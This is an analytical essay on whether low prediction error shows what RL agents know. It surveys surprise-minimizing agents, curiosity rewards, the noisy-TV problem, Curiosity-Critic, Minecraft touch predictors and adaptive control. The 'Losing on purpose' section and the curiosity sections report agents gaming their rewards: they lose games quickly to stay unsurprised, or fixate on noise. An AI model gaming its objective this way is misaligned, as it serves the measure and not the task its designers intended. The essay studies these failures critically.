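The SMiRL agent eventually played Tetris without dying, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for dying. In two Doom scenarios it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while the experimenters threw boxes at it. Novelty-seeking agents got worse at Tetris and Doom as training went on, and the novelty-seeking robots jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

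Low surprise can require knowledge when the world keeps disturbing the agent. That knowledge is in the policy, since the probability model only records how often each square was full. For Tetris and Doom, Berseth and colleagues used a form of Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward that would follow from each available action. These estimates cover actions the agent does not take, as the working definition of knowledge requires, but they concern only future surprise. For the humanoid, they used a method that adjusts the policy directly and does not need an estimate for each action, so the robot may have learned to react well and little else.

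The disturbances also limit what an agent has to learn. A robot on a pedestal needs to know how its body responds to a push, but nothing about the ground below.

One environment tested whether agents would accept surprise now in return for less later. Enemies chase the agent through a house with a safe room, and the doors leading to it are in different places each time. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room. With an extra reward for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early on and much less afterwards. This policy fits Seth and colleagues' argument that minimizing error in the long run favours exploration, but the agent discovered it with the help of a separate reward for novelty.

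### Losing on purpose

The good results in Tetris and Doom depended on changes to the rules. In Doom, SMiRL agents learned to end the episode as soon as they could, because that took them back to a familiar starting state, so the experimenters had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents quickly stacked the pieces in a single tower, which ended the game before the board had changed much. The experimenters then cleared the board after each loss and let the episode continue, keeping the record of all earlier states.

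These agents avoided surprise by losing quickly, much as an agent could by staying in a dark room. They became skilful only when losing no longer let them escape the disturbances. Low surprise is therefore not a sign of skill just because the environment is unstable; the agent must also have no easy way to escape the disturbances.

In another experiment, Berseth and colleagues put pictures of a chosen Tetris board into the record before play began. The agent then arranged its blocks to resemble the picture, a box in one case and a checkerboard in another. The same reward produced different behaviour when the agent started with different expectations, which illustrates Friston's point that surprise is relative to a model.

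### Adversarial surprise

A second policy can supply the disturbances if the environment does not. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) had two policies take turns controlling one agent, one trying to create surprise and the other to reduce it.

Their analysis assumes that the environment has hidden states, each of which produces observations at random, and that no observation can come from two different states. A room with flashing lights is an example, if the lights keep changing but the agent can always tell which room it is in. The entropy of the agent's observations is then the sum of two parts:

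H(observations) = average of H(observation | state) + H(states).

The first part measures the noise in the places the agent visits, and the second measures how varied those places are. Fickinger and colleagues define a dark room as any state whose observations have the lowest entropy. If every room has flashing lights, the dark room is the one where the lights are most predictable.

An agent that minimizes this sum stays in one dark room. An agent that maximizes it, and can divide its time freely, spends time in each state in proportion to 2ʰ, where h is the entropy of that state's observations in bits. With three silent rooms and one that produces 10 bits of noise, the maximizing agent would spend 1,024/1,027 of its time, or 99.7%, in the noisy room. Neither agent learns much about the other rooms.

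In the game, the Explore policy acts for a set number of steps, and then the Control policy takes over. Control's reward is the log probability of each observation, as in SMiRL. Explore's reward is the negative of what Control receives on its next turn, so Explore is rewarded for leaving the agent somewhere hard to recover from. In the experiments, only the second half of Control's turn counted, so Control had time to take actions that are surprising at first but reduce surprise later.

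Fickinger and colleagues prove that this game makes the agent explore the whole environment if there are enough dark rooms. Suppose the agent can get from any state to some dark room in exactly T steps, and back again as quickly. Control can then always finish its turn in a dark room, so Explore cannot make the final observation noisier. Explore can only vary which dark room Control ends up in, and it does best by using all of them. The agent therefore comes within T steps of every state. The guarantee is weak if dark rooms are rare, because T is then large.

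They tested the method in a small grid world with four rooms, some empty and some with lights that changed colour at random. During training, the adversarial agent visited all four rooms. The lights distracted the novelty seeker, while the SMiRL agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall.

In a version with one dark room and one noisy room, the Control policy first learned to go to the dark room. The Explore policy responded by learning to go back to the noisy room and stop as far from the door as possible, so that Control would run out of time. Control then learned to shut the door while it was in the dark room, which made it harder for Explore to leave.

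The adversarial agent, which was not trained on the games' scores, outscored four other methods in three of four Atari games. SMiRL did best in the fourth, Freeway, where avoiding surprise largely means not getting hit by cars. Fickinger and colleagues ran each method six times and plotted the top three runs, so these results show the methods at their best.

Control's low surprise is better evidence of knowledge than a SMiRL agent's in an environment where little happens, because an opponent chooses where Control starts. This holds only while the opponent can still reach difficult situations. If Control permanently blocked access to them, its surprise would be low for the same reason as any agent's in a dark room.

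### Curiosity as prediction error

Other researchers have rewarded agents for high prediction error. Predictions tend to be worst where an agent has little experience, so the reward should encourage it to explore. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) used this reward to train an agent that crossed much of the first level of Super Mario Bros. with no other reward.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried the idea in 54 environments, mostly Atari games, without giving the agents any game reward. The reward for each step was

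r = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ),

where xₜ is the current image, aₜ the action, and φ a network that summarizes the next image as a list of features. In practice they used the squared error in predicting the features. Unlike SMiRL's model, this one predicts the result of a particular action, so its error says more about what the agent knows of its actions' effects.

The agents earned more game reward than random play in 75% of the Atari games when the features came from a network trained to pick out what the agent can control, and in 70% when they came from an untrained random network. In a larger run, an agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers lay out new things to guide players forward.

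Agents rewarded for seeking surprise avoided dying because death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict. The SMiRL agents in Doom, which were rewarded for avoiding surprise, sought an early end because what followed was predictable.

### The noisy screen

Rewarding prediction error also rewards irreducible error, so in the lever example an agent that already knew p would receive a reward of 0.469 bits per press forever. A screen of 100 pixels, each black or white at random, would give a reward of 100 bits at every step. The agent's error in front of such a screen stays high even though the agent has nothing left to learn. This is the noisy-TV problem, and Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* gives light shimmering off a waterfall as a natural equivalent.

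Burda and colleagues did not see this effect in their games, so they built a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms to test for it. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents with only this reward never found the goal in any trial. Agents also rewarded for curiosity typically learned to reach it every time.

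The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the television to a random channel. Their learning curves show that this slowed learning drastically, though they give no single figure for the delay. Some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. All the agents were still rewarded for reaching the goal, and an agent with curiosity alone would have had less reason to leave the television.

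Randomness is only one cause of persistent error. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues list four causes of prediction error. The predictor may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may be too simple or lack necessary information, or training may have failed to find the best version of the model. The first cause makes error useful for exploration, but the agent observes only the total error, not how much each cause contributes.

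They changed what the agent predicts. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The target is deterministic, and the second network can represent it. Agents trained with this method, called RND, often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of the game Montezuma's Revenge when they also received the game's reward. The SMiRL and adversarial surprise experiments both used RND as the novelty seeker. Low error in RND shows that an observation is familiar, but not that the agent knows what an action would do, because the second network never predicts the results of actions. A screen of noise can still attract the agent, since each random picture is a new observation.

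*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that most methods that reward the error of a learned model of the environment use deterministic models, which can limit them when outcomes are random. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, instead trained a network to predict both the next observation and how much it would vary. The reward for each predicted quantity is

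r = (outcome − prediction)² − ησ²,

where σ² is the predicted variance and η sets how much of it to subtract. For a fair coin scored as 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5, the squared error is 0.25, and so is the variance. With η = 1, an agent that has learned this gets no reward for watching the coin.

They first tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary network kept giving much larger rewards for the random pairs, but theirs came to reward both kinds equally. In grid mazes with a noisy television, their agent explored widely, while an agent rewarded for raw prediction error did not. Without the television, the two agents did about equally well.

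### Learning progress

An older remedy is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both versions of curiosity in 1991, one that rewards prediction error and one that rewards its reduction. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write a one-step form of the second as

r = e(s, a | θₜ) − e(s, a | θₜ₊₁),

where e is the error in predicting the result of action a in state s. The predictor has parameters θₜ before it learns from the result and θₜ₊₁ afterwards. Watching noise doesn't improve an agent's future predictions, so this reward should disappear in front of a noisy screen.

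An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error may still be rewarded for noise when the errors before and after an update are measured on the same outcome. Suppose a predictor estimates a fair coin toss, scored as 0 or 1, by moving halfway towards each result. If its estimate is 0.5 and the coin comes up 1, the estimate moves to 0.75. The error on that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the agent gets a reward of 0.25. But the new estimate is no better for the next toss, when the error will be 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability, an average of 0.5. The agent can keep earning an average of 0.25 per toss without learning anything. Smaller updates reduce this false reward, but they also slow real learning.

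Testing the updated predictor on fresh outcomes would solve the problem, but it would require more data and computation. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* reports that methods based on improvement had been hard to scale up because they required a lot of computation.

### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang would like to reward a broader measure of progress, the total fall in error after each update over everything the agent has seen so far. Checking every past experience at every step would be very slow, but the sum simplifies if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, because an experience's error after one update cancels with its error before the next. Each experience then contributes its error when it happened minus its error at the end of training.

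The agent doesn't yet know what its error will be at the end of training, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The reward becomes

r = e(s, a | θₜ) − φ(s, a),

where φ is the critic's estimate of the error that will remain. The critic learns from the error after each update. Because it combines many such errors, including those from similar states, its estimate is more stable than any single one. Setting φ to zero gives Schmidhuber's reward for raw error, and setting it to the error after one update gives one-step learning progress. With a good critic, the reward approximates the excess error, apart from any part that the predictor is too limited to remove.

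The experiment used a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in the left half always showed the same pattern, while those in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. An agent explored the grid for 35,000 steps. Every 100 steps, the experimenters measured how well it could predict the patterns in all 450 cells of the left half, wherever it was at the time. They repeated this with five random seeds.

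| Reward | Final error on the left half | Time there in the last 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic with true noise levels | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The agent rewarded for raw error ended up in the noisy half and learned almost nothing about the learnable half. The agent rewarded for one-step learning progress did much better, but still worse than one moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang point out that random movement is unusually effective in this grid because there are no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. They have not yet tested the method in more complex environments.

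The time spent in the left half does not fully explain the results. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor score of the agent that sought rarely visited cells to the time it spent in the noisy half. But that agent spent less time there than the random agent did near the end of training, and its final error was more than twice the random agent's.

The test avoids the problem of easy predictions because it covers cells the agent is not visiting. An agent rewarded for low error could move back and forth between two cells in the left half until it had memorized both patterns. Its prediction error as it moved would then be zero, but the test would also include its predictions for the other 448 cells.

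### Predictive curiosity in robots

In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to simulated robot arms that learn to see. One network learns to compress camera images and reconstruct them, and another predicts how the compressed image will change after an action. The robot gets one reward for images it reconstructs badly and another for actions whose results it predicts unusually badly:

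r = max(0, log(e + ε) − log(b + ε)).

Here e is the current prediction error, b is the error that a third network predicts for that situation, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithms finite. The reward is about 0.69 when e is twice b, and zero when e is no higher than b. This isn't strictly learning progress, because it doesn't compare errors before and after learning. But a situation that stays hard to predict loses most of its reward as b rises to match e.

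Without this adjustment, the robot tended to make large, jerky movements, which produced large prediction errors whether or not it learned anything useful from them. Its movements were smoother with the adjustment, but still varied.

Zarifis and colleagues tested how well the robot could reconstruct 3,000 images of itself in random positions, which they had generated separately from its training. After 10 million steps, the robot with the adjusted reward had an error 14.5% lower than with the reconstruction reward alone. Adding the unadjusted prediction error instead lowered the error by 6.8%, while random actions raised it by 25.9%. When the scene included objects, the robot with the adjusted reward also moved them further, by up to 17.9 centimetres on average compared with 12.2.

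The test images did not depend on where the robot chose to go, so it could not do well just by keeping still. However, the test measured only how well the robot could reconstruct what it saw, and a robot could improve at that without getting much better at predicting the results of its actions.

### When learning progress is zero

Like interactivity, learning progress is zero both for an agent that knows everything about its environment and for one in a dark room, because neither has any excess error left to reduce on the actions it takes. The lever example shows both cases:

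| Agent | Error per step (bits) | Expected learning progress (bits) | Uncertainty about p (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows p and presses | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows p and stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not know p and stays | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Curiosity-Critic's reward is also zero for all three agents if the critic is accurate, because each agent's error is as low as possible for the action it takes.

Of the two agents that stay, only the ignorant one could learn anything by pressing. But an agent is rewarded only for progress it actually makes, so it needs some reason to expect progress elsewhere before it will leave a dark room.

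In the Curiosity-Critic experiment, the policy gave the agent a reason to leave. Bhaskara and Wang started every cell with the same high estimated value, so the agent tended to leave cells whose rewards were lower than this estimate. It also took a random action 30% of the time. A progress-seeking agent that lacked these features and expected little reward outside the dark room could stay there indefinitely.

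An agent's total progress over its lifetime is more informative than its current rate of progress. If progress is measured as information gained about p, the total approaches 1 bit on average for an agent that keeps pressing the lever and is zero for an agent that always stays. But the total can still be misleading. The small agent that relearned electricity prices every season would keep adding to its total without retaining what it had learned before, and an agent whose designer told it p at the start would know everything about the lever with a total of zero.

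## A touch predictor in Minecraft

An agent that keeps acting and learning can still have a low prediction error without knowing much about its environment, if the events that would reveal its ignorance are rare. *What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski; preprint 2020, journal version 2023) gives two examples, a thought experiment and an agent in Minecraft.

### The square pulse

The thought experiment has a signal that is usually 0, jumps to 1 for a while and then drops back to 0, as a bump sensor might during a collision. The task is to estimate the signal's general value function with a discount factor of 0.3. If the discounted sum is scaled so that a constant signal of 1 has a value of 1, the signal at the next step has 70% of the weight. A perfect estimate therefore rises and falls just before the signal does.

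One estimator repeats the signal's last value, so it registers a collision only after it has happened. The other is inaccurate, but it rises and falls ahead of the signal. The first estimator has the lower error over the period that Kearney and colleagues plot.

For example, suppose the signal is 1 for 20 steps in every 100. The repeating estimator has a squared error of 1 on the step before the signal rises and again on the step before it falls. Small errors on the other steps bring its total to about 2.2. An estimator with perfect timing that is always off by 0.2 has a total of 100 × 0.04, or 4. The estimator with perfect timing has the lower total only if the pulses come more often than about once every 55 steps.

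*What is a Good Prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020), an early version of the paper, calls the repeating estimate redundant because the agent could use the signal itself.

### Touch, touch-left and touch-right

The Minecraft experiment simplifies Ring's thought experiment, which builds a floor plan out of predictions. Ring imagines a robot with a camera and an extendable finger. The first prediction is what the touch sensor will read if the robot extends its finger now. The second is what the first prediction will be after the robot turns 30 degrees left. More turns give twelve predictions, arranged around the robot like the numbers on a clock, and later layers predict the distance to a wall. Ring notes that the robot can learn the second prediction once it has learned the first one well.

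Kearney and colleagues built the first two layers. Their agent moved around a walled pen 30 blocks square. The base of each wall had its own colour, and each wall had a silver column in the middle. At every step, the agent received an image and a bit that showed whether it was touching something. It learned three predictions, whose policies appear in Kearney's doctoral thesis, *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel* (2023):

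| Prediction | Policy | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Reach out | Whether the agent will feel something |
| Touch-left | Turn left | The touch prediction after the turn |
| Touch-right | Turn right | The touch prediction after the turn |

The touch predictor had two versions. The first used 100 randomly chosen pixels and the touch bit, which a tile coder turned into on-off features by dividing the range of possible inputs into overlapping boxes. The second had only one input, which was always 1, so its prediction was a single number that did not depend on what the agent saw. That number went up when the agent reached out and felt a wall, and down when it felt nothing.

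Kearney and colleagues chose the second version because any designer could see that it was inadequate, and they wanted to find out whether a standard error measure would show this.

### How they measured error

The agent did not reach out at every step, so its experience did not directly show whether each touch prediction was correct. The experimenters could have interrupted it and made it reach out, as White and colleagues did with their robot. But the early version of the paper points out that such interruptions take time away from other learning and can be dangerous. For example, an agent would have to jump off a cliff to test its prediction that the fall would be fatal.

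They instead used a measure called RUPEE, the Recent Unsigned Projected Error Estimate, from White's 2015 thesis, *Developing a Predictive Approach to Knowledge*. The agent can calculate it while doing other things:

RUPEE = √|h · average(δe)|.

Here δ is the temporal-difference error, e records which inputs were recently active, and the average covers recent steps. The vector h is a running estimate of how much of the error each input could account for.

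The experiment consisted of 30 trials of 250,000 steps each. The single-number predictor accumulated less error by this measure than the tile-coded one, so it appeared to predict better.

Plots of the predictions suggested the opposite. Kearney and colleagues averaged the predictions over 150 occasions when the agent approached a wall and then turned left. The tile-coded prediction rose as the agent approached and fell as it turned away, while the single number rose only after the agent had touched the wall.

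RUPEE gives the single number a good score partly because it counts only the errors that a predictor could correct with the inputs it has. For a one-step prediction from one constant input, RUPEE is roughly the absolute value of the average error, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose one reach in 50 touches a wall and the predictor always gives 0.02. It is too high by 0.02 on 49 reaches and too low by 0.98 on one. These errors add up to zero, so RUPEE is zero.

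White's thesis presents the measure as an estimate of learning progress, and Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that it does not imply accuracy. The Minecraft result therefore shows that the single-number predictor had little left to learn from its one input, but not that it would also have had the lower mean squared error.

### Building on the wrong prediction

The problem became clearer in the second layer. All the touch-left and touch-right predictors received the pixels, the touch bit and a touch prediction, which was enough to learn from. They differed only in which touch predictor they were built on.

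Suppose the agent has just touched a wall in front of it and turns left, so the wall is now on its right. Turning does not change the single number, which is still high from the last touch. The target for touch-left is the touch prediction after a left turn, so it is high even though there is nothing on the left. The target for touch-right would be just as high after a right turn. Both predictors therefore learn to track how recently the agent touched something.

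The plots showed this confusion. The touch-right prediction built on the single number rose before the agent had turned, while there was still nothing on its right. Touch-left predicted a wall on the left when the wall was on the right. The predictors built on the tile-coded version matched the room much better. An agent navigating by the faulty predictions would treat open floor as blocked, though the experiment did not test navigation.

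The early version of the paper suggests judging a prediction by the error of other predictions that depend on it. That would have helped little in this experiment. The RUPEE of the predictors built on the single number was only slightly higher than that of the others, because RUPEE compares each predictor with its own faulty target rather than with the room.

### Rare events and average error

The agent in this experiment varied its actions, moved around, met walls and could learn from them. But most of the pen is open floor. If the agent can stand on any of 900 squares and face in four directions, only 120 of the 3,600 combinations, or 3.3%, put it directly in front of a wall. The average error over all steps is therefore a poor measure of how well it predicts walls.

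Consider a signal that is 0 on 98% of steps and 1 on the other 2%. A predictor that always gives 0 has a mean squared error of 0.02. Suppose another predictor gives 0.8 before every 1 and 0.15 before every 0. Its mean squared error is

0.02 × 0.2² + 0.98 × 0.15² = 0.023,

which is slightly worse. But if a 1 means a collision, an agent that brakes whenever this prediction exceeds 0.5 will never hit anything. With the other predictor, it will hit every wall.

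Dividing the error by the variance of the signal, as White and colleagues did, only partly helps. The variance is 0.0196, so the predictor that always gives 0 scores 1.02 and the other scores 1.17. The first score correctly shows that a constant prediction explains none of the variance, but the more informative predictor still scores worse because its outputs are badly scaled. If a later stage of learning replaced 0.15 with 0 and 0.8 with 1, its error would disappear. Rescaling would barely help the constant predictor, since even the best constant, 0.02, has an error of 0.0196.

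### Would a weighted error be enough?

One could blame the averaging rather than prediction error itself. If each 1 counts 49 times as much as each 0, the two outcomes have equal weight overall. The predictor that always gives 0 then has an error of 0.5, while the other predictor has an error of 0.03. Experimenters could get the same effect by choosing test moments better, for example by placing the agent in front of a wall half the time and making it reach out.

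The reply is largely right about these examples, because no constant prediction can have a low error both in front of walls and away from them. The experiments therefore show that a particular average can mislead, but they leave open whether accuracy across all the relevant situations could also mislead.

However, someone has to know which moments are relevant. Giving more weight to the 1s would not reveal the flaw in the estimator that repeats the square pulse, because it is right for most of the pulse. The test would have to concentrate on the steps just before the signal changes, where that estimator's squared error is 1 and the other's is 0.04. Kearney and colleagues point out that a test covering only some situations implicitly treats errors there as more important than errors elsewhere. They also want agents to choose among many predictions without a designer's help, which rules out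 having a designer pick weights for every signal.

Weights can also distort what an agent learns if it trains on the weighted error. If the true chance of a wall is 2% and each 1 counts 49 times, a prediction of 0.5 has the lowest weighted error. Using the weights only to choose between trained predictors reduces this problem, but still favours predictors that exaggerate the chance of a wall.

### The relevance of a predictor's inputs

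Kearney and colleagues propose looking at the learning process itself. Each of their predictions is a weighted sum of its inputs. Every input has a weight w and its own step size α, which controls how far the weight moves in an update. Their method raises an input's step size when successive updates go in the same direction, because one large update would have been more efficient. It lowers the step size when the updates overshoot. They then calculate

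relevance = |w|/α.

Relevance is high when an input has a large effect on the prediction and its weight has settled. An input with a weight of 0.5 has a relevance of 50 if its step size is 0.01, but only 2 if its step size is 0.25.

They repeated the Minecraft experiment with this method. For touch-left and touch-right, the step sizes alone distinguished the two versions, because they shrank in the predictors built on the tile-coded version but stayed at about 0.25 in those built on the single number. For the touch predictors themselves, the step sizes became small in both versions. They shrank in the tile-coded predictor as it learned, and in the single-number predictor because its updates followed no consistent direction. Relevance distinguished these two predictors because the single number's weight stayed small.

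Experiments with a robot arm in Kearney's thesis also show that step sizes are hard to interpret alone, because uninformative sensor readings can either lower or raise them. When the experimenters replaced the readings of four elbow sensors with strong noise, the average step size for those sensors fell from 0.00065 to 0.00037. When they replaced the readings with a nearly constant value, as if the sensors were stuck, the largest step sizes roughly doubled.

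The relevance measure takes little compute, and an agent can calculate it without interrupting what it is doing or knowing the correct predictions. But the single-number predictor may have scored low only because touching a wall is rare. Its weight should settle near the fraction of reaches that touch something. If that fraction is 2% and the step size is 0.01, its relevance is 2. If the agent instead predicted whether it would feel nothing, the weight would settle near 0.98 and the relevance would be 98, although the predictor would contain no more knowledge of the room.

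The experiment also compared a reasonable predictor with one its designers knew was bad, so it does not show whether relevance can rank two reasonable predictors. Kearney's thesis describes the measure as a heuristic.

### Accuracy and usefulness

If the decision is specified, one can measure a prediction's usefulness directly. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) defines the value of a prediction as how much it lowers the expected loss from a decision, compared with the expected loss of a decision-maker who has the same observations but treats the outcome as independent of them.

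Suppose a robot loses 10 points for hitting a wall and 1 point for braking, and a wall is ahead on 2% of steps. If the robot can't tell when a wall is ahead, it never brakes, because it would lose an average of 0.2 points per step by carrying on, compared with 1 by braking. With a perfect prediction, it brakes on 2% of steps and loses an average of 0.02 points per step, so the prediction saves it 0.18 points per step. The badly scaled predictor saves as much if the robot brakes whenever the prediction exceeds 0.5, and the predictor that always gives 0 saves nothing.

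This value depends on the decision as well as the prediction. If braking had no downside, the robot could brake at every step, and even a perfect prediction would have no value. The robot would still know where the walls were, so we can't conclude that it lacks knowledge just because its predictions aren't useful.

Kearney's thesis later describes an agent whose decisions shape what it predicts. In a test called Monsoon World, the agent chooses at each step whether to water a field, but it cannot see whether the season is wet or dry. It can infer the season from predictions such as how long it will be until watering makes the crops grow. The method adjusts what the agent predicts to reduce the error in its estimates of future reward. The agent found predictions that worked about as well as ones an expert specified.

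The feedback in this method is a prediction error, and it comes from the actions the agent takes. In the lever example, the agent that always stays predicts its reward perfectly, so without a separate reason to explore, it would never learn through this method to predict what the lever does.

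## A controller that works with the wrong parameters

Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s. An adaptive controller estimates the parameters of a system while controlling it. *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Campi and Kumar, 1998) describes the standard approach, certainty equivalence, in which the controller acts as if its current estimate were true. The estimate has to fit data that the controller's own actions helped produce.

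### Two parameters and one gain

Suppose a plant follows

y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t),

where y is the output, such as a room's distance from its target temperature, and u is the controller's input. The true values are a = b = 1. The controller always applies u = −0.5y, and engineers call the factor 0.5 its gain. The output then halves at every step, for example from 8 to 4, 2 and 1.

A model with a = 2 and b = 3 predicts 2y − 1.5y, which is also 0.5y, so its prediction error is zero as long as the rule stays the same. If the rule changes to u = −y, the real output goes to 0 in one step. The model predicts 2y − 3y = −y, so starting from 8, its predictions alternate between −8 and 8 indefinitely.

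Every pair with a − 0.5b = 0.5 fits the original data equally well. One such pair is a = 0.5 and b = 0, which would mean the input has no effect. Another is a = 0 and b = −1, which would mean the input pushes the output in the wrong direction.

Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, use nearly the same example, with random noise added to the output. The noise keeps y and u varying forever, but u is still a fixed multiple of y, so more data do not help to find a and b. Knowing the gain does not help either, though knowing a would be enough to find b. They also warn against methods that relate output to input without allowing for the feedback. In this example, such a method would give y = −2u, which is the controller's rule solved for y.

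A second gain settles the matter. If the controller uses a gain of 0.5 when y is 8 and a gain of 1 on the next step, it applies −4 both times, and the output goes from 8 to 4 to 0. This gives two equations,

8a − 4b = 4 and 4a − 4b = 0,

and only a = b = 1 satisfies both. Without noise, the controller has to change its gain before the output reaches 0, because after that every gain gives an input of 0.

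Gustavsson and colleagues add that engineers generally cannot tell from the recorded data whether the experiment could identify the plant. But they also show that prediction-error methods give correct estimates under many kinds of feedback, and that the most informative experiment may require feedback.

### The right gain from the wrong model

An adaptive controller changes its gain as its estimates change, which can expose a wrong model. Suppose it is designed to bring the output to 0 in one step, so it sets its gain to its estimate of a divided by its estimate of b. If it estimates a = 2 and b = 3, the gain is 2/3. Its model predicts that the next output will be 0, but the actual output is y/3, so the controller has to revise its estimates.

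With a = b = 3, the controller chooses a gain of 1, predicts 0 and observes 0. This is the best possible gain for its goal, although both parameters are three times too large and nothing it observes will correct them.

Whether good control leads to correct estimates depends on the goal and the plant. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) studies controllers designed to keep both the output and the input small. It finds that near-optimal control guarantees correct estimates only if the matrix that plays the role of a has full rank, which for a single output means a is not zero.

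If squared outputs and squared inputs are penalized equally and a = b = 1, the best gain is 0.618, and the output shrinks to 0.382 of its previous value at each step. The pair a = 1.618 and b = 2 would predict the same motion at this gain. But a controller using that pair would choose a gain of about 0.70 and predict that the output would shrink to 0.22 of its previous value. It would actually shrink to 0.30, so the mistake would show up as prediction error. If a is zero, the output returns to 0 without help and the best input is always zero, so the controller never learns b, which leaves it in the same position as the agent that never pressed the lever.

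### Closed-loop identification

In 1974, Mandl studied certainty equivalence in Markov decision processes, where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Mandl proved that the most likely model converges to the true one if any two candidate models assign different transition probabilities to every action in every state. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that even a two-armed bandit violates this condition. Two models of the bandit can predict the same rewards for one arm even if they differ on the other.

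Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, dropped Mandl's condition and studied the case of a finite list of candidate models. Each model comes with a control rule, and at every step the controller follows the rule of the model that best fits the data so far. They proved that the estimate converges to a model whose transition probabilities match the true ones under that model's own rule, though they may not match under other rules. Control theorists call this closed-loop identification, because the controller has identified only the loop formed by the plant and its current rule. In reinforcement-learning terms, the model is accurate on-policy.

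For example, suppose a running machine has a 10% chance of breaking down at each step. An ordinary repair works half the time. A new repair method works 20% of the time under model A and 80% under model B. The controller uses the ordinary repair when its model is A and the new method when its model is B. B is correct, and the controller starts with it.

The controller switches to A if the new method's failures ever outnumber its successes. This happens with probability 1/4, most often because the first attempt fails. After the switch, the controller makes only ordinary repairs. The two models agree about those, so the estimate never changes again. The machine then runs 83% of the time, exactly as A predicts, though it would run 89% of the time with the new method.

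The opposite mistake, believing B when A is true, corrects itself, as excessive optimism about a new economic policy does. *Exploration Through Reward Biasing* (2019) gives a short argument that the bias always runs in this direction. Once the estimate has settled,

best reward under the estimate = actual reward from its rule ≤ best reward under the truth.

The equality holds because the estimated model correctly predicts the results of the control rule that is optimal under it. The best performance achievable under the estimated model therefore cannot be higher than the best achievable in the true system, but it can be lower.

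### Favouring the more promising model

P. R. Kumar and Becker proposed a remedy in 1982 that counteracts this bias. Their controller chooses the model m that maximizes

α(t) J(m) + (1/t) log-likelihood of the data under m,

where J(m) is the best average reward possible in m. The bonus α(t) shrinks to zero, so the data eventually outweigh it wherever there are data. But it shrinks slowly enough that tα(t) grows without limit, so a promising model cannot stay rejected because of a few early failures.

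Let α(t) be 1/√t in the machine example. When failures outnumber successes by one, A's log-likelihood is higher than B's by ln 4, or 1.39. B predicts 1/18 more running time, so its bonus advantage, on the same scale, is √t/18. This exceeds 1.39 after about 620 steps, so the controller tries the new method again. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* reports that reward-biased estimation leads to a policy with the best long-term average reward.

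Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (*Optimistic World Models*, 2026) argue that recent agents such as DreamerV3 and STORM have the same problem. These agents fit a world model to recorded experience and then train their policy on imagined experience from that model, which is close to certainty equivalence. Mete and colleagues added a training term that pushes imagined transitions towards higher rewards. On a set of Atari games with limited training data, DreamerV3's average score rose from 97% to 153% of the human level. On Private Eye, a game with rare rewards, the modified agent scored nearly twice as much as the original after 40 million steps.

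These scores measure reward, not the accuracy of the world model. The added term makes the model fit the recorded data less closely than it could, but it leads the agent to collect data it otherwise wouldn't.

### Persistent excitation

Persistent excitation is the condition that a controller's signals vary enough to identify the parameters. In the two-parameter example, the signals at each step are y and u. They are persistently exciting if there is a window length T and a positive number δ such that, in every window of T steps,

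Σ (py + qu)² ≥ δ

for all p and q with p² + q² = 1. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, gives the equivalent condition for continuous signals.

The rule u = −0.5y violates this condition because y + 2u is always zero. A model therefore predicts perfectly if its error in b is twice its error in a. The model with a = 2 and b = 3 is one example, since its error is 1 in a and 2 in b.

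When the condition holds, low prediction error does show knowledge of the parameters. If there is no noise and a model's parameters are wrong by Δa and Δb, its total squared error in any window is at least

δ(Δa² + Δb²).

For the two steps with different gains, the largest possible δ is about 2.3. The model with a = 2 and b = 3 must therefore have a squared error of at least 11.7 over those steps. Its actual squared error is 16, because it predicts −4 on the second step, where the output is 0.

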